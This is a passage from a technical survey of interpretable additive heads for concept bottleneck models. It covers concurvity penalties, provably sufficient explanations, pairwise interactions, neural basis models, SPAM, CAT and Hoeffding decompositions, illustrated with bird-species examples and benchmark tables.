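Corr is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the heights of two curves over the cases in a training batch. R is the average absolute correlation over all pairs of curves, so it lies between 0 and 1. λ is the weight of this penalty, not of the concept loss in joint training. If every pair of non-flat curves has zero correlation, concurvity is impossible, for the same reason that perpendicular arrows can't cancel each other out. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, but computing R takes only about a millisecond on a laptop for 64 to 256 inputs.

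The first test of the penalty used artificial data in which the answer equals x₁, and x₂ is either an exact copy of x₁ or closely correlated with it. On exact copies, a neural additive model without the penalty used both curves, while the penalty pushed it towards using one. Which one it used depended on the starting weights. When the correlation was 0.9, training with the penalty led the model to use x₁, the right input, more often than x₂.

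On six real tables, they trained models at 50 values of λ, ten times each, to measure how much accuracy falls when concurvity is reduced. On Californian house prices, R fell from about 0.2 to 0.05 while the error rose from 0.59 to 0.66. That increase of 0.07 is considerable, because it would remove about two fifths of the additive model's advantage over linear regression on these data, which was 0.166 in the tests by Agarwal and colleagues. Weaker penalties raised the error less, and on a census table for predicting income the curves were hardly correlated to begin with.

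They also compared 60 house-price models trained with the penalty and 60 trained without it. The curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out without the penalty and were nearly flat with it. The curve for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other inputs, barely changed. The penalty also made the importance of each input vary less between runs. But for strongly correlated inputs, such as latitude and longitude, the importances formed two clusters, because the penalty made each model rely mainly on one of the two inputs, and which one differed between runs.

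The more common remedy is an L1 penalty on the size of the contributions. In the bird example, it would rule out head D, whose contributions of 5 and −2 are needlessly large, but it would penalize A, B and C equally, because the sizes of their contributions all add up to 3. On the house prices, it removed more detail than the concurvity penalty, including the peaks in the latitude curve at San Francisco and Los Angeles.

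The concurvity penalty doesn't help with yes-or-no concepts, because a curve over such a concept can only stretch or shift it, which doesn't change the size of its correlations. In the example, the correlation between breast and belly is 0.96, so R is 0.96 for both heads C and D, and it would still be 0.96 if the weights were a thousand times smaller. R drops to zero only when one weight is exactly zero, and the penalty provides no gradient toward that point. The penalty can work only when the curves can bend, which requires graded concepts, such as measurements or soft scores.

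When soft concept scores are trained jointly with the curves, the penalty's gradient also reaches the encoder, because R depends on the scores as well as the curves. Training can then reduce R by making the breast and belly scores less alike than the breasts and bellies in the photographs are. This can't happen with the fixed columns of data that Siems and colleagues used. A jointly trained concept model would need to block that gradient or have a concept loss strong enough to outweigh it.

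### The case against calling additive models interpretable

In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) urge caution in calling these models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use. They give four reasons, using formulas and artificial data but no real data sets.

The most basic problem is that the data constrain only the sum of the curves, so the height of each one is arbitrary. Centring the curves, as Agarwal and colleagues do, solves this for concepts too. A less obvious form of the problem occurs in models with pairwise terms, because a function of two inputs can absorb effects that belong to only one of them. For two hard concepts, the pairwise term is a four-cell table that can include each concept's own weight as well as the weight of their product, so a reader may see an interaction where there is none. The known remedy is to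 require every pairwise term to average to zero over each of its inputs.

Their next objection is concurvity, which they say gets worse with flexible curves like those of neural additive models. In a concept model, this applies only to graded or soft scores, because an additive head over hard concepts is just linear.

They also argue that a method that always returns the same curves can hide other models that are equally good. Their example has seven inputs and the answer

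y = 2x₁² + x₅³ + 2 sin(x₆) + noise,

where x₅ is itself x₃² plus a little noise. Siems and colleagues had reported a success on the same data: their penalty ranked x₁, x₅ and x₆ as the three most important inputs, while an unpenalised model had ranked x₄ and x₂ above x₅. Zhang and colleagues trained additive models on chosen subsets instead. The error was 0.528 with x₁, x₅ and x₆, and 0.539 with x₃ in place of x₅, with a spread of about 0.01 over five runs. Someone who had only the data would have little reason to prefer x₅. They accept a single model where the aim is to automate decisions and predictable behaviour is what counts. Where the aim is to learn about the data, they recommend showing experts several good models.

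This objection applies fully to concepts, since lists of bird attributes tend to include the same colour for several body parts. By comparing the plots of heads A and B side by side, a birdwatcher would see that the data are not enough to determine whether the breast or the belly matters, which she could not learn from either head's plots alone.

Their last objection is that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other. They generate data from

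f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂,

with a correlation of 0.9 between the inputs. As λ increases, the correlation between the fitted curves falls, but a nonlinear dependence remains, so a reader still can't separate the two contributions. They suggest a penalty on dependence of any kind.

This example is weaker than the others. Zhang and colleagues treat the downward slopes, −0.1x₁ and −0.1x₂, as the individual effects. But the function can also be written as 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.5|x₁ − x₂|, where the individual effects slope upwards. The function contains an interaction that no additive model can represent, and how much of that interaction to credit to each input is a matter of convention. The objection does not apply to hard concepts, because two yes-or-no quantities with zero correlation are independent.

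### Explanations with a proof

A person can ask which inputs settle a particular prediction, instead of asking for the effect of each input. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of inputs as sufficient for a given case and radius ε if the predicted class stays the same whenever those inputs keep their values and all the others move by up to ε, in any combination. The full set is always sufficient, so only small sets are informative. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if no member can be dropped without making it insufficient, and cardinally minimal if no sufficient set has fewer members. Hoeffding concept bottleneck models, a later design, explain image predictions with subset-minimal sets, which are called prime implicants there.

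Suppose a bird has a score of 2. Within the allowed range, its crest score could lower this by at most 1.9, its eye ring by 0.8, its bill length by 0.7 and its wing bar by 0.4. Fixing the crest is enough, because the other three together can lower the score by only 1.9. But a program that starts with all four fixed and frees them one at a time may free the crest first. It then can't free anything else, so it returns the eye ring, bill length and wing bar, a subset-minimal set that is three times as large as necessary.

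The example also shows why additive models make the problem easier. The worst case for several free inputs is the sum of their separate worst cases, so freeing the least harmful inputs first always leads to a smallest set. In a general network, worst cases don't add up like this, and finding a smallest set can take exponentially many checks in the number of inputs, each of which is NP-hard.

Bassan and colleagues then use a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output, to find how far each curve can fall within the allowed range. They repeatedly halve the interval known to contain each curve's lowest value, working on all the curves in parallel, until they can rank the inputs with certainty. A binary search through the ranking then finds the smallest sufficient set. For 23 inputs, this search takes about five checks of the whole model.

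They tested this on three tables of ordinary features and averaged the results over 50 cases, leaving out trivial ones such as those that needed every input. ε was 0.01 for breast cancer and 0.5 for the two credit tables, with inputs on a normalised scale. The comparison methods free one input at a time, in a fixed order or one based on how sensitive the prediction is to each input.

| Data | Inputs | Bassan and colleagues | Fixed order | Sensitivity order |
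|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 4.0 inputs, 36 s | 16.6 inputs, 635 s | 16.3 inputs, 637 s |
| CREDIT | 20 | 3.8 inputs, 133 s | 12.4 inputs, 474 s | 3.8 inputs, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 23 | 5.6 inputs, 318 s | 15.6 inputs, 146 s | 9.5 inputs, 250 s |

The sets are much smaller in most comparisons, but on FICO HELOC the method was slower than both alternatives, taking five minutes to explain one prediction.

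Bassan and colleagues also question whether plots show the model exactly, since software draws a plot from a finite number of points. When they replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, an explanation took five to seven seconds, but the verifier confirmed only 31 percent of these explanations on CREDIT and 25 percent on FICO HELOC. They conclude that a dip between two sampled points can mislead a reader. These percentages may overstate the danger, because the samples also replaced the checks of the whole model, and 1,000 points can't cover the combinations of 15 or 20 free inputs. A person who adds up the lowest points of separate plots doesn't have to cover those combinations.

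Hard concepts don't require a verifier, because each curve has only two points and its worst case is obvious. Sorting the concepts by their worst cases gives a smallest set. Bassan and colleagues credit earlier work with this result for linear models over yes-or-no inputs. But the radius has to be at least 1, or a hard concept can't change.

The method is less straightforward with 200 species. The difference between two species' scores is still a sum of curves, so the method can explain why a bird is a crow rather than a raven. But comparing the crow with all 199 rivals at once means using the highest of their scores, which is not a sum of curves. Bassan and colleagues propose handling this comparison the same way, but a concept that matters against one rival may not matter against another, so a single ranking of the concepts is not guaranteed to produce a smallest set.

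Proving an explanation correct doesn't remove the ambiguity between heads either. For a bird with a yellow breast and belly, and a radius of 1, the smallest sufficient set is the breast for head A, the belly for head B, and either one for head C. Each explanation is correct for its own head, but the data give little basis for choosing among the heads.

### What interactions do to the proofs

Interaction terms make an additive model more expressive, but they can make its explanations harder to prove. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study sums of functions that may each take several inputs. They prove that for some fixed limit on the number of inputs per function, finding a smallest sufficient set is already as hard as for a general network. Under standard assumptions, the number of verifier queries must grow exponentially in the worst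 case, whereas for a purely additive model it grows at most in proportion to the model's size. The theorem does not establish that pairwise terms are enough to cause this.

The difficulty comes from inputs that appear in more than one function. In an example with three yes-or-no inputs, Refaeli and colleagues fix x₁ and x₃ at 1 and leave x₂ free. If x₂ is 0, the two functions contribute −2 and 3. If x₂ is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so fixing x₁ and x₃ is sufficient to determine the prediction. But adding the lowest value of each function gives −4, which can never occur.

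One of their two solutions is to accept this pessimism. They call a set strongly sufficient if the prediction stays the same even when a shared input can take a different value in each function. The worst cases can then be added up again, and an optimisation program can search for the smallest strongly sufficient set. Every such set is sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary. On a diabetes table small enough for exhaustive search, strongly sufficient sets had 0.82 inputs on average, while the true minimum was 0.62. For one heart patient, their method returned five findings, including chest-pain type and exercise-induced angina, while a simpler search returned eight. They write that no explanation with four or fewer findings exists, but by their own definitions the result rules out only smaller strongly sufficient sets.

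The other solution merges functions that share inputs until no two groups overlap. It finds a true minimum, but the computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest group. This could be a serious obstacle for a bird model. Fifty pairwise terms, the number Kishimoto and colleagues allowed in one of their settings, could link 51 concepts into a single group, which has more than two quadrillion subsets. Interactions found in real data may form smaller groups. On two medical tables, an automatic search produced groups of at most four inputs.

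Refaeli and colleagues tested both solutions on nine tables with ε = 0.1. In models with every pair, strong sufficiency gave smaller sets than both one-at-a-time searches on only four tables, though it was faster on eight. In models with small groups, the merging method gave the smallest sets on all nine. They also compared these models with purely additive ones:

| Data | Model | Accuracy | Inputs in explanation | Seconds |
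|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | additive | 0.862 | 1.22 | 6 |
| | all pairs | 0.889 | 1.57 | 72 |
| | small groups | 0.878 | 1.26 | 50 |
| COMPAS | additive | 0.665 | 3.69 | 4 |
| | all pairs | 0.674 | 6.58 | 26 |
| | small groups | 0.680 | 2.56 | 40 |
| Heart disease | additive | 0.853 | 2.85 | 1 |
| | all pairs | 0.853 | 3.79 | 131 |
| | small groups | 0.853 | 2.46 | 183 |

Interactions did not improve accuracy on the heart disease data, and they made explanations more than 100 times slower. On the bicycle rental data, raising the interaction order from two to four increased accuracy from 0.916 to 0.930, but at order four only 32 percent of cases got an explanation within the one-hour limit.

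The small radius also makes the results look better. When continuous inputs in the heart-disease model could vary over their whole range, the average explanation included 61 percent of the inputs instead of 29. The larger figure is more relevant for concepts, since a person who corrects "has a crest" moves the score from one end of its range to the other.

All these proofs take the concept scores as given. In Havasi and colleagues' example of cats and dogs, the leaky scores for fur and tail may be provably sufficient for "cat", although both animals have fur and a tail. The proofs also cover changes to the scores, not to the photographs. A change in lighting can shift many scores at once, including those the explanation holds fixed.

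## Neural basis models: additive curves over bird attributes

Agarwal and colleagues tested additive curves on tables with at most a few dozen columns. An additive head for the birds has 22,400 curves. If each curve had its own network, the head would have about 143 million parameters to learn from CUB's 5,994 training photographs, about 30 per species.

### One network for all the curves

Inputs in large data sets tend to be correlated, so their curves should have parts in common. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, build on this idea. Their neural basis model has a single network with one input and, by default, 100 outputs. Each output is a basis function, a curve that serves as an ingredient for every concept's shape function. The shape function of concept i is a weighted sum of these ingredients:

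f_i(c_i) = a_i1 h₁(c_i) + a_i2 h₂(c_i) + … + a_iB h_B(c_i).

Here h₁ to h_B are the basis functions, and the coefficient a_ik is the weight of the k-th function in concept i's curve. Training fits the network and the coefficients together.

A small example needs only two basis functions, h₁(c) = c and h₂(c) = |c − 0.5|. The tent-shaped bill curve that expressed rule A, 2 − 20 × |bill length − 0.5|, is 2 − 20h₂. A straight line for the crest is a multiple of h₁. The sum h₁ + h₂ is flat up to c = 0.5 and then rises, which might suit tail length.

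The model saves much more by a second step. It learns one curve per concept, and each species only scales that curve:

y_r = b_r + Σ_i w_ir f_i(c_i).

The sizes of the networks that Radenovic and colleagues used give these totals for 112 concepts and 200 species, leaving out the species constants:

| Head | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|
| Linear | 22,400 |
| A network for every concept and species | 143 million |
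| Shared basis functions, separate curve for every species | 2.3 million |
| A network for every concept, scaled for each species | 739,000 |
| Neural basis model as published | 96,000 |

In their experiments, Radenovic and colleagues let the neural additive model scale its curves in the same way, so their comparison of the two designs tests only the basis functions.

Scaling also makes the head easier to read, because a person looks at 112 plots, plus a list of weights for each species. But it restricts what the head can express. If one species' score should peak at a bill length of 0.3 and another's at 0.7, the shared curve needs both peaks, so both species get both. On a table of forest types, Radenovic and colleagues tried giving each input five curves instead of one. Accuracy rose from 73.7 to 74.4 percent with five times as many numbers to learn, and they kept to one curve for the birds.

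Joint training would face a new difficulty when all the species scale the same curve, because a flat stretch in that curve blocks the gradient from every species at once. With separate curves, some species' curves may still slope where others are flat.

For interactions, the model adds a second network with two inputs and 200 outputs, and builds each pairwise function from those:

f_ij(c_i, c_j) = Σ_k b_ijk u_k(c_i, c_j).

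The 6,216 pairs of bird concepts then need about 2.5 million parameters, instead of the 41 million needed with a separate network for each pair. Both designs still fit every pair, so the reader has 6,216 heat maps unless someone prunes them.

### How the photographs became scores

Radenovic and colleagues started from CUB's annotations of 15 body parts, which come with labels such as "orange leg" or "striped wing". An image network represented each photograph as a 14 × 14 grid, and they trained a linear classifier for each attribute to score the cells. An attribute's score for the photograph was its highest cell score. They treated left and right wings as the same part and ended up with 278 attributes.

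The head therefore received soft concepts, which matters because an additive head over hard concepts is only a linear head. The attributes also differ from the usual 112, so accuracies from the two lists are not directly comparable. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that the usual 112 are reduced from CUB's 312.

They then ran the same classifiers on a larger and harder collection, 414,847 training photographs of 1,486 bird species from iNaturalist. It has no attribute labels, so they could not measure how accurate the classifiers' scores were. A third data set, Common Objects, is a private collection of Instagram pictures of household objects, with 2,618 attributes. The task is to find and name the objects, and performance is measured by mean average precision. In all three cases the training was sequential, meaning the encoder was fixed before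 the head was trained on its scores.

These are the results from 2022, in percent and averaged over ten runs:

| Head | CUB | iNaturalist birds | Common Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 74.51 | 39.32 | 19.17 |
| Neural additive model | 76.32 | 41.94 | 20.56 |
| Neural basis model | 76.83 | 42.27 | 21.68 |
| Neural additive model with pairs | 77.13 | 45.91 | – |
| Neural basis model with pairs | 77.70 | 46.84 | 23.78 |
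| Deep network | 76.84 | 45.84 | 23.76 |

On CUB, the deep network beat the linear head by 2.33 points. The neural additive model closed 78 percent of that gap, and the neural basis model closed all but 0.01 points of it. Adding pairwise terms put the basis model 0.86 points ahead of the deep network. On iNaturalist, the gap was 6.52 points, and the basis model's curves alone closed only 45 percent of it. Adding pairwise terms closed the rest and put the model a point ahead of the deep network. On the household objects, the curves closed 55 percent of the gap and the pairwise terms closed the rest.

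Interactions may matter more on iNaturalist because it has more than seven times as many species to tell apart with the same 278 attributes. It also has about 280 training photographs per species, so a model has a better chance of learning attribute pairs without fitting noise. Too little data may also explain why XGBoost reached only 71.86 percent on CUB, below the linear head.

Kishimoto and colleagues had put the limit for a neural additive model that includes every pair of features at about 100 features. Radenovic and colleagues trained such a model on 278 attributes, which form 38,503 pairs, by rewriting the code and using a machine with eight graphics processors. The limit evidently depends a lot on the code and hardware.

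### What the gain from curves means

The model's design suggests that the 2.3-point gain on CUB may come from rescaling the attribute scores. Because all species scale the same curve, the head is a linear head that reads each attribute on a new scale. The old scale was probably poor, because the highest of 196 cell scores is not the probability that the bird has orange legs, and an orange twig in one cell might be enough to raise it. A curve that corrects for this would help every species, even if bird species do not depend on attributes in curved ways.

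To separate the explanations, one could fit a curve for each attribute to predict only that attribute's label, and then put a linear head on the corrected scores. If the result matched 76.83 percent, the gain would come from the scale of the scores. Radenovic and colleagues did not run this experiment, test interventions, or measure leakage, which a more flexible head could also exploit.

The size of the gain is also somewhat uncertain. CUB and iNaturalist had no separate test photographs in this study, so Radenovic and colleagues chose each model's settings on the same validation photographs they used for the final scores. They call reporting on the validation split common practice in computer vision. The basis model had five settings to tune and the linear head had two, so the basis model had more chances to score well by luck. Still, the gain on CUB is 2.3 points, or 134 photographs, and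 luck in tuning is unlikely to account for all of it.

To test whether retraining gives the same curves, Radenovic and colleagues trained 100 models of each kind on Californian house prices with different starting weights. The average standard deviation of the curves' heights between runs was 0.20 for the basis model and 0.99 for the neural additive model. The difference was largest where there were few data, since a separate network has little to constrain it there. They also plotted curves for six CUB species from 20 basis models and judged that these did not diverge much.

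In *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2025) later measured a smaller advantage. They varied the training data as well as the starting weights, and scored instability on nine tables of ordinary features (lower is better). On the house prices, the basis model scored 0.039 and the neural additive model 0.045. The basis model was more stable on six of the nine tables, tied on one and less stable on two.

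Park and colleagues found worse results for pairwise terms. On three artificial data sets whose real terms were known, they ranked each fitted model's terms by importance. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. The basis model with pairs scored between 0.48 and 0.52, and the neural additive model with pairs between 0.31 and 0.38. A head like this may predict well even though its most prominent heat maps show interactions that do not exist. Their own model uses the known remedy, which is to make pairwise terms average to zero over each input, and its rankings scored between 0.94 and 1.

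That remedy would not resolve the yellow breast and yellow belly example, because heads A and B both meet the zero-average condition after centring.

### Products in place of curves

The three researchers behind the neural basis model also tried leaving the curves out. Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, propose a model called SPAM, which adds up weighted concepts and weighted products of concepts. A separate weight for each pair of the 278 attributes and each of the 200 species would mean 7.7 million weights. SPAM gets its products from squares instead:

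y_r = b_r + Σ_i w_ir c_i + Σ_m λ_rm (u_m1 √c₁ + u_m2 √c₂ + … + u_mK √c_K)².

Multiplying out a square gives a term for every pair of concepts. All species share the weights u, but each species has its own λ, which sets how much each square counts. The square roots keep the products on the same scale as the concepts. For example, the product of scores 0.5 and 0.6 is 0.3, lower than either, but its square root is about 0.55.

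A single squared term is enough for rule B. For hard concepts, (crest − eye ring)² is 1 when the bird has exactly one of the two features and 0 otherwise, so the score 2 × (crest − eye ring)² − 1 is positive exactly when rule B holds.

On the same bird scores, SPAM with pairs reached 77.86 percent on CUB and 46.05 percent on iNaturalist, beating the deep network on both. When Dubey and colleagues replaced the square roots with learned curves, accuracy was 77.62 percent on CUB and 46.89 percent on iNaturalist. They conclude that curves are unnecessary on these data sets once the model has interactions. This holds for CUB, but the curves still added 0.84 points on iNaturalist. Adding products of three concepts changed little. The best version of SPAM with these products lost accuracy on CUB and reached 47.22 percent on iNaturalist.

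These results further weaken the case for curves on CUB. Curves alone gained 2.3 points over the linear head, products alone gained 3.4, and both together gained no more than products alone. The two additions seem to correct many of the same mistakes. Their effects are hard to separate completely because √(c₁c₂) is nonlinear in c₁ even when c₂ is fixed, so a product can model some of the nonlinearity that a curve would.

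The form of the products also affected the results. A linear head with a separate weight for every plain product reached only 76.17 percent on CUB and 42.92 percent on iNaturalist. SPAM has far fewer weights, which probably makes it less likely to fit noise, although the square roots may also have helped.

With a penalty that pushes weights to zero, SPAM stayed competitive on CUB using only 6 percent of the possible pairs, or about 2,300. A person can't read that many, but might read the few that contributed most to one prediction. Dubey and colleagues tested explanations of this kind on people. Participants first saw eight photographs of two species, with the model's prediction and an explanation for each. They then saw explanations without photographs and guessed which species the model had predicted. Each explanation listed the seven largest contributions, and for SPAM about three of the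 seven were pairs.

Participants guessed correctly 71 percent of the time with SPAM, 67 percent with the linear head and 65 percent with LIME applied to a deep network. About 150 people tested each kind of explanation. The difference between SPAM and the linear head was only just statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.038). Explanations with more than seven terms made people less accurate.

The study is useful because much of the evidence for readability consists of plots that nobody tested on readers. But the task was easy, with species pairs such as a western gull and a purple finch, or a Baltimore oriole and a Pacific loon. Random guessing gives 50 percent, and the analysis excluded everyone who got the first question wrong. The study tested lists of contributions, so it gives no evidence on whether people can read shape functions.

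No one outside the group appears to have repeated the bird experiments on these 278 scores. Facebook Research released code for both models as *nbm-spam*, but its instructions cover three tabular datasets and no image datasets.

### Concepts learned from groups of features

Labelling attributes takes a lot of expert work. Duong, Wu and colleagues (2024) try to avoid it in *CAT*, where the user only has to sort a table's columns into named groups. To predict the price of Airbnb listings, they sorted 126 columns into amenities, host, listing, reviews, property and location. A small network turns each group into one number, called a concept, and a Taylor polynomial combines the six numbers. The polynomial is a sum of the concepts and their products up to a chosen order, here two or three. As in SPAM, a compressed form keeps the number of coefficients down.

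The second-order polynomial for the prices has 27 terms besides the constant, while SPAM applied to the 126 columns would have 8,127. Location and property contribute most, and their interaction is the largest. The error was 0.549, compared with 0.668 for the neural additive model, 0.566 for second-order SPAM and 0.544 for a deep network.

The few terms have familiar names, but each name only identifies what goes into a score and doesn't explain what the score means. On the plot for location, the scores run from about −0.8 to −0.2. Even a person who knows the neighbourhood well cannot say whether a flat's location should score −0.58 or −0.3, because no true value exists. She can check whether a bird has orange legs but cannot check or correct this score, so interventions are impossible and leakage has no clear meaning. Duong and colleagues present the lack of true values as an advantage because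 users don't have to provide labels.

The grouping guarantees that the location score depends only on the five location columns, but it doesn't show how the score depends on them. When Duong and colleagues fed the six learned numbers into a plain linear model, the error was 0.607. So about half of CAT's improvement over the neural additive model comes from the networks that form the concepts, where a reader cannot follow it.

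This can matter, as in the COMPAS data on reoffending, where CAT puts age, sex and race into one concept called "demographic". Agarwal and colleagues could see the contribution of race as a curve and set it to zero, but in CAT race has no curve of its own. Accuracy rose only from 67.0 to 67.9 percent with third-order terms.

For images, CAT takes its concepts from a method that looks for separate factors of variation without labels. On 30,000 photographs of celebrity faces, it used nine factors with names like "hair length", "skin tone" and "hair azimuth" to predict gender. The third-order model reached 77.3 percent, the neural additive model 74.4 and a deep network 77.7. The names make these factors look more like ordinary concepts, but again there were no labels to show how closely the "hair length" factor matches actual hair length. Duong and colleagues did not compare CAT with models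 that use annotated concepts or test it on CUB.

The later paper *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) uses the same collection of faces with five labeled concepts. The language model GPT-5 suggested the concepts, and the labels came from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches a picture. The AUC for gender was 0.893 with a linear head, 0.922 with a neural additive model with pairs, and 0.936 with the new Bayesian model, which also adds up functions of one or more concepts. A person could check these five concepts against the photographs, although the labels came from a model. CAT's scores are accuracies on other concepts, so comparing them with these AUCs doesn't show which approach predicts better.

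## Hoeffding concept bottleneck models: additive curves taken from boosted trees

In the bird experiments of Radenovic and colleagues, every head could use all 278 attributes, so the results do not show whether curves still help when each class is limited to a few concepts. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) compare additive curves with a linear head at three, five and ten concepts per class on eight image data sets. Their model fits boosted trees to the concept scores and then rewrites the trees as a sum of curves. They also argue that the linear head is a source of leakage.

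### How a straight line brings in irrelevant concepts

The argument concerns leakage between concepts, where one concept's score carries information about another. Bénard and colleagues simulate a class score that depends on a single concept, c₁, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score is 0 until c₁ reaches 0.5 and then equals 10 × (c₁ − 0.5). A second concept, c₂, falls from 1 to 0 as c₁ goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 0. For example, c₁ could stand for "long bill" and c₂ for "short bill". Once c₁ is known, c₂ adds no information about the class.

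A linear head that uses only c₁ explains 80 percent of the variance in the class score. With both concepts it explains 94 percent because, apart from a little noise,

class score = −5 + 10c₁ + 5c₂.

The straight line in c₁ is too low for short bills, and c₂ raises it back to zero. The linear head therefore puts a positive weight on "short bill" for a species with a long bill. A head that can fit a curve to c₁ doesn't need c₂. The Hoeffding method explained 99 percent of the variance and left the curve for c₂ almost flat.

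Something similar may happen in real models. On EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, a linear head with five concepts per class counted "streetlights and road signs" in favour of "Sea & Lake". The simulation shows that a linear head can use such a concept to compensate for a curve it cannot fit, but nobody tested whether that happened here.

### From concept scores to trees

The concept encoder is CLIP, and a concept's score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's representations of the picture and the concept's name. These similarities typically range from about 0.1 to 0.3, so Bénard and colleagues rescale each concept's scores so that the lowest in the training set is 0 and the highest is 1. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't affect the trees, which depend only on the order of the scores.

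For each class, XGBoost then learns to separate that class from all the others. Its output is a sum of 100 trees. Each tree can combine several concepts, so a person can't read the sum directly. The TreeHFD algorithm from *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) turns the sum into curves.

### The Hoeffding decomposition

There are many ways to write a function of several concepts as a constant, plus functions of one concept, plus functions of two, and so on. The decomposition that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948, and that later statisticians extended to correlated inputs, picks one of them. It requires that, for every function f_J of a set J of concepts and every smaller set I within J,

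E[f_J(c_J) | c_I] = 0.

For two concepts, this means the curves f₁ and f₂ average to zero over the data. The pairwise function f₁₂ must also average to zero among all pictures with the same score for c₁, and among all pictures with the same score for c₂. Any part of the function that single-concept curves can express must therefore go into those curves.

Take the product crest × eye ring, and suppose that each feature occurs in half of all birds, independently of the other. The decomposition is

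¼ + ½(crest − ½) + ½(eye ring − ½) + (crest − ½)(eye ring − ½).

Having either feature makes it more likely that the bird has both, so each feature gets a curve that isn't flat, and the pairwise term contains only the remainder. With the same frequencies, if the score is +1 for birds that satisfy rule B and −1 for the others, both curves are flat and the pairwise term contains the whole score.

To see why there is only one such decomposition, suppose there were two for the same function. Subtracting one from the other gives differences that add up to zero:

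d₀ + d₁(c₁) + d₂(c₂) + d₁₂(c₁, c₂) = 0.

The condition makes d₁₂ uncorrelated with any function of c₁ alone or c₂ alone. Since d₁₂ equals −(d₀ + d₁ + d₂), it is uncorrelated with itself and must be zero. Taking averages shows that d₀ is zero too, which leaves d₁(c₁) = −d₂(c₂). If every combination of scores can occur, c₂ can vary while c₁ stays fixed, so d₂ is constant. Its average is zero, so it is zero everywhere, and so is d₁. The argument that d₂ is constant fails under exact concurvity, for example if the breast and belly scores are always equal.

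TreeHFD works on one tree at a time. It divides the concepts' range into a grid, using all the tree's cut points for each concept. Each curve then has one value per interval, and each pairwise function has one value per cell. A least-squares fit finds the values that best reproduce the tree's predictions and satisfy the averaging conditions, and TreeHFD adds up the results over all trees. On nine tabular datasets with ordinary features, Bénard found that the curves and pairwise functions together left between 0.1 and 3 percent of the variance in XGBoost's output unexplained.

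In the image experiments, the final head contains only the curves, because no pairwise function was important enough to be among the few terms kept for each class. The head is therefore the additive part of the boosted model and cannot express rule B. Bénard and colleagues suggest adding a new concept where an interaction matters. For rule B, that concept might be "crest without eye ring".

### A few concepts for each class

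The experiments compare heads at the same number of effective concepts, a measure from *VLG-CBM* (2024). For a linear head, it is the number of nonzero weights divided by the number of classes. Srivastava, Yan and Weng introduced it because a linear head can be accurate even when the concepts mean nothing. They prove that if each "concept" is a random mixture of an image network's features, and there are at least as many mixtures as features, a linear head on the mixtures can match any linear classifier on the features.

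Allowing only five concepts per class makes this harder. Under that limit, random mixtures reached 25.4 percent accuracy on CUB with a CLIP network, while Srivastava and colleagues' trained concepts reached 60.4 percent. But with ResNet-18, another image network, random mixtures reached 68.9 percent, compared with 75.8 percent for the trained concepts and 53.5 percent for the method of Oikarinen and colleagues. Keeping the number of effective concepts small therefore limits leakage but doesn't rule it out.

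The limit also makes explanations more complete. When Srivastava and colleagues took an unrestricted head from Oikarinen and colleagues' method and kept only the five largest weights for each class, 49 percent of its predictions on CUB changed. A list of the top five contributions from such a head therefore omits much of what determines its predictions.

There is no agreed target for the number of effective concepts. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares methods at about 30, while Srivastava and colleagues recommend five. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extends the measure to count the concepts that contribute to each decision.

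To reach a target, the Hoeffding model ranks each class's curves by their share of the variance in the class score and keeps those above a threshold. It then adds up the rises and falls of each remaining curve. If rises make up more than 80 percent of the total movement, the curve must rise in the final fit, and if they make up less than 20 percent, it must fall. Other curves stay unconstrained. These constraints suit yes-or-no concepts, whose scores should push a class in only one direction unless they leak. XGBoost and TreeHFD then run again on the chosen concepts with the constraints, and a final shift makes every curve start at zero.

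Most of the curves are flat at low scores, change sharply around a threshold and are flat again at high scores. Bénard and colleagues interpret the threshold as the point where CLIP has recognised the concept. As with the neural basis model, the curves may partly be correcting the scale of the scores. Each curve counts as one effective concept, just like a weight, although it contains many more numbers. When the two heads have equal counts, they involve the same number of concept names, but the curves take longer to read than the weights.

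### Prime implicants

The explanation for a single prediction is a prime implicant, which is a subset-minimal sufficient set as Bassan and colleagues define it, except that the other scores can take any value instead of only values within a radius. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives the example of college admissions, where a poor entrance exam and poor grades are enough for a rejection.

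Suppose a model with three concepts has to choose between species A and species B:

| | Score in the photograph | Adds to A | Adds to B | A's lead | Lowest possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Crest | 0.9 | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Long bill | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Eye ring | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | −5 |

The model predicts A with a lead of 2.5. If all three scores could change, the lead could fall to −5. Fixing the crest score raises this worst case by 4, fixing the bill score raises it by 3, and fixing the eye ring score raises it by 0.5. Fixing both the crest and bill scores raises it to 2, so these two concepts are sufficient for A. Both are needed, since the worst case is −1 with only the crest fixed and −2 with only the bill fixed. The prime implicant therefore consists of the current values of the crest and long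 bill concepts. A list of the largest contributions would leave out the bill because its score adds nothing to either species, even though the model would predict B if the bill were long.

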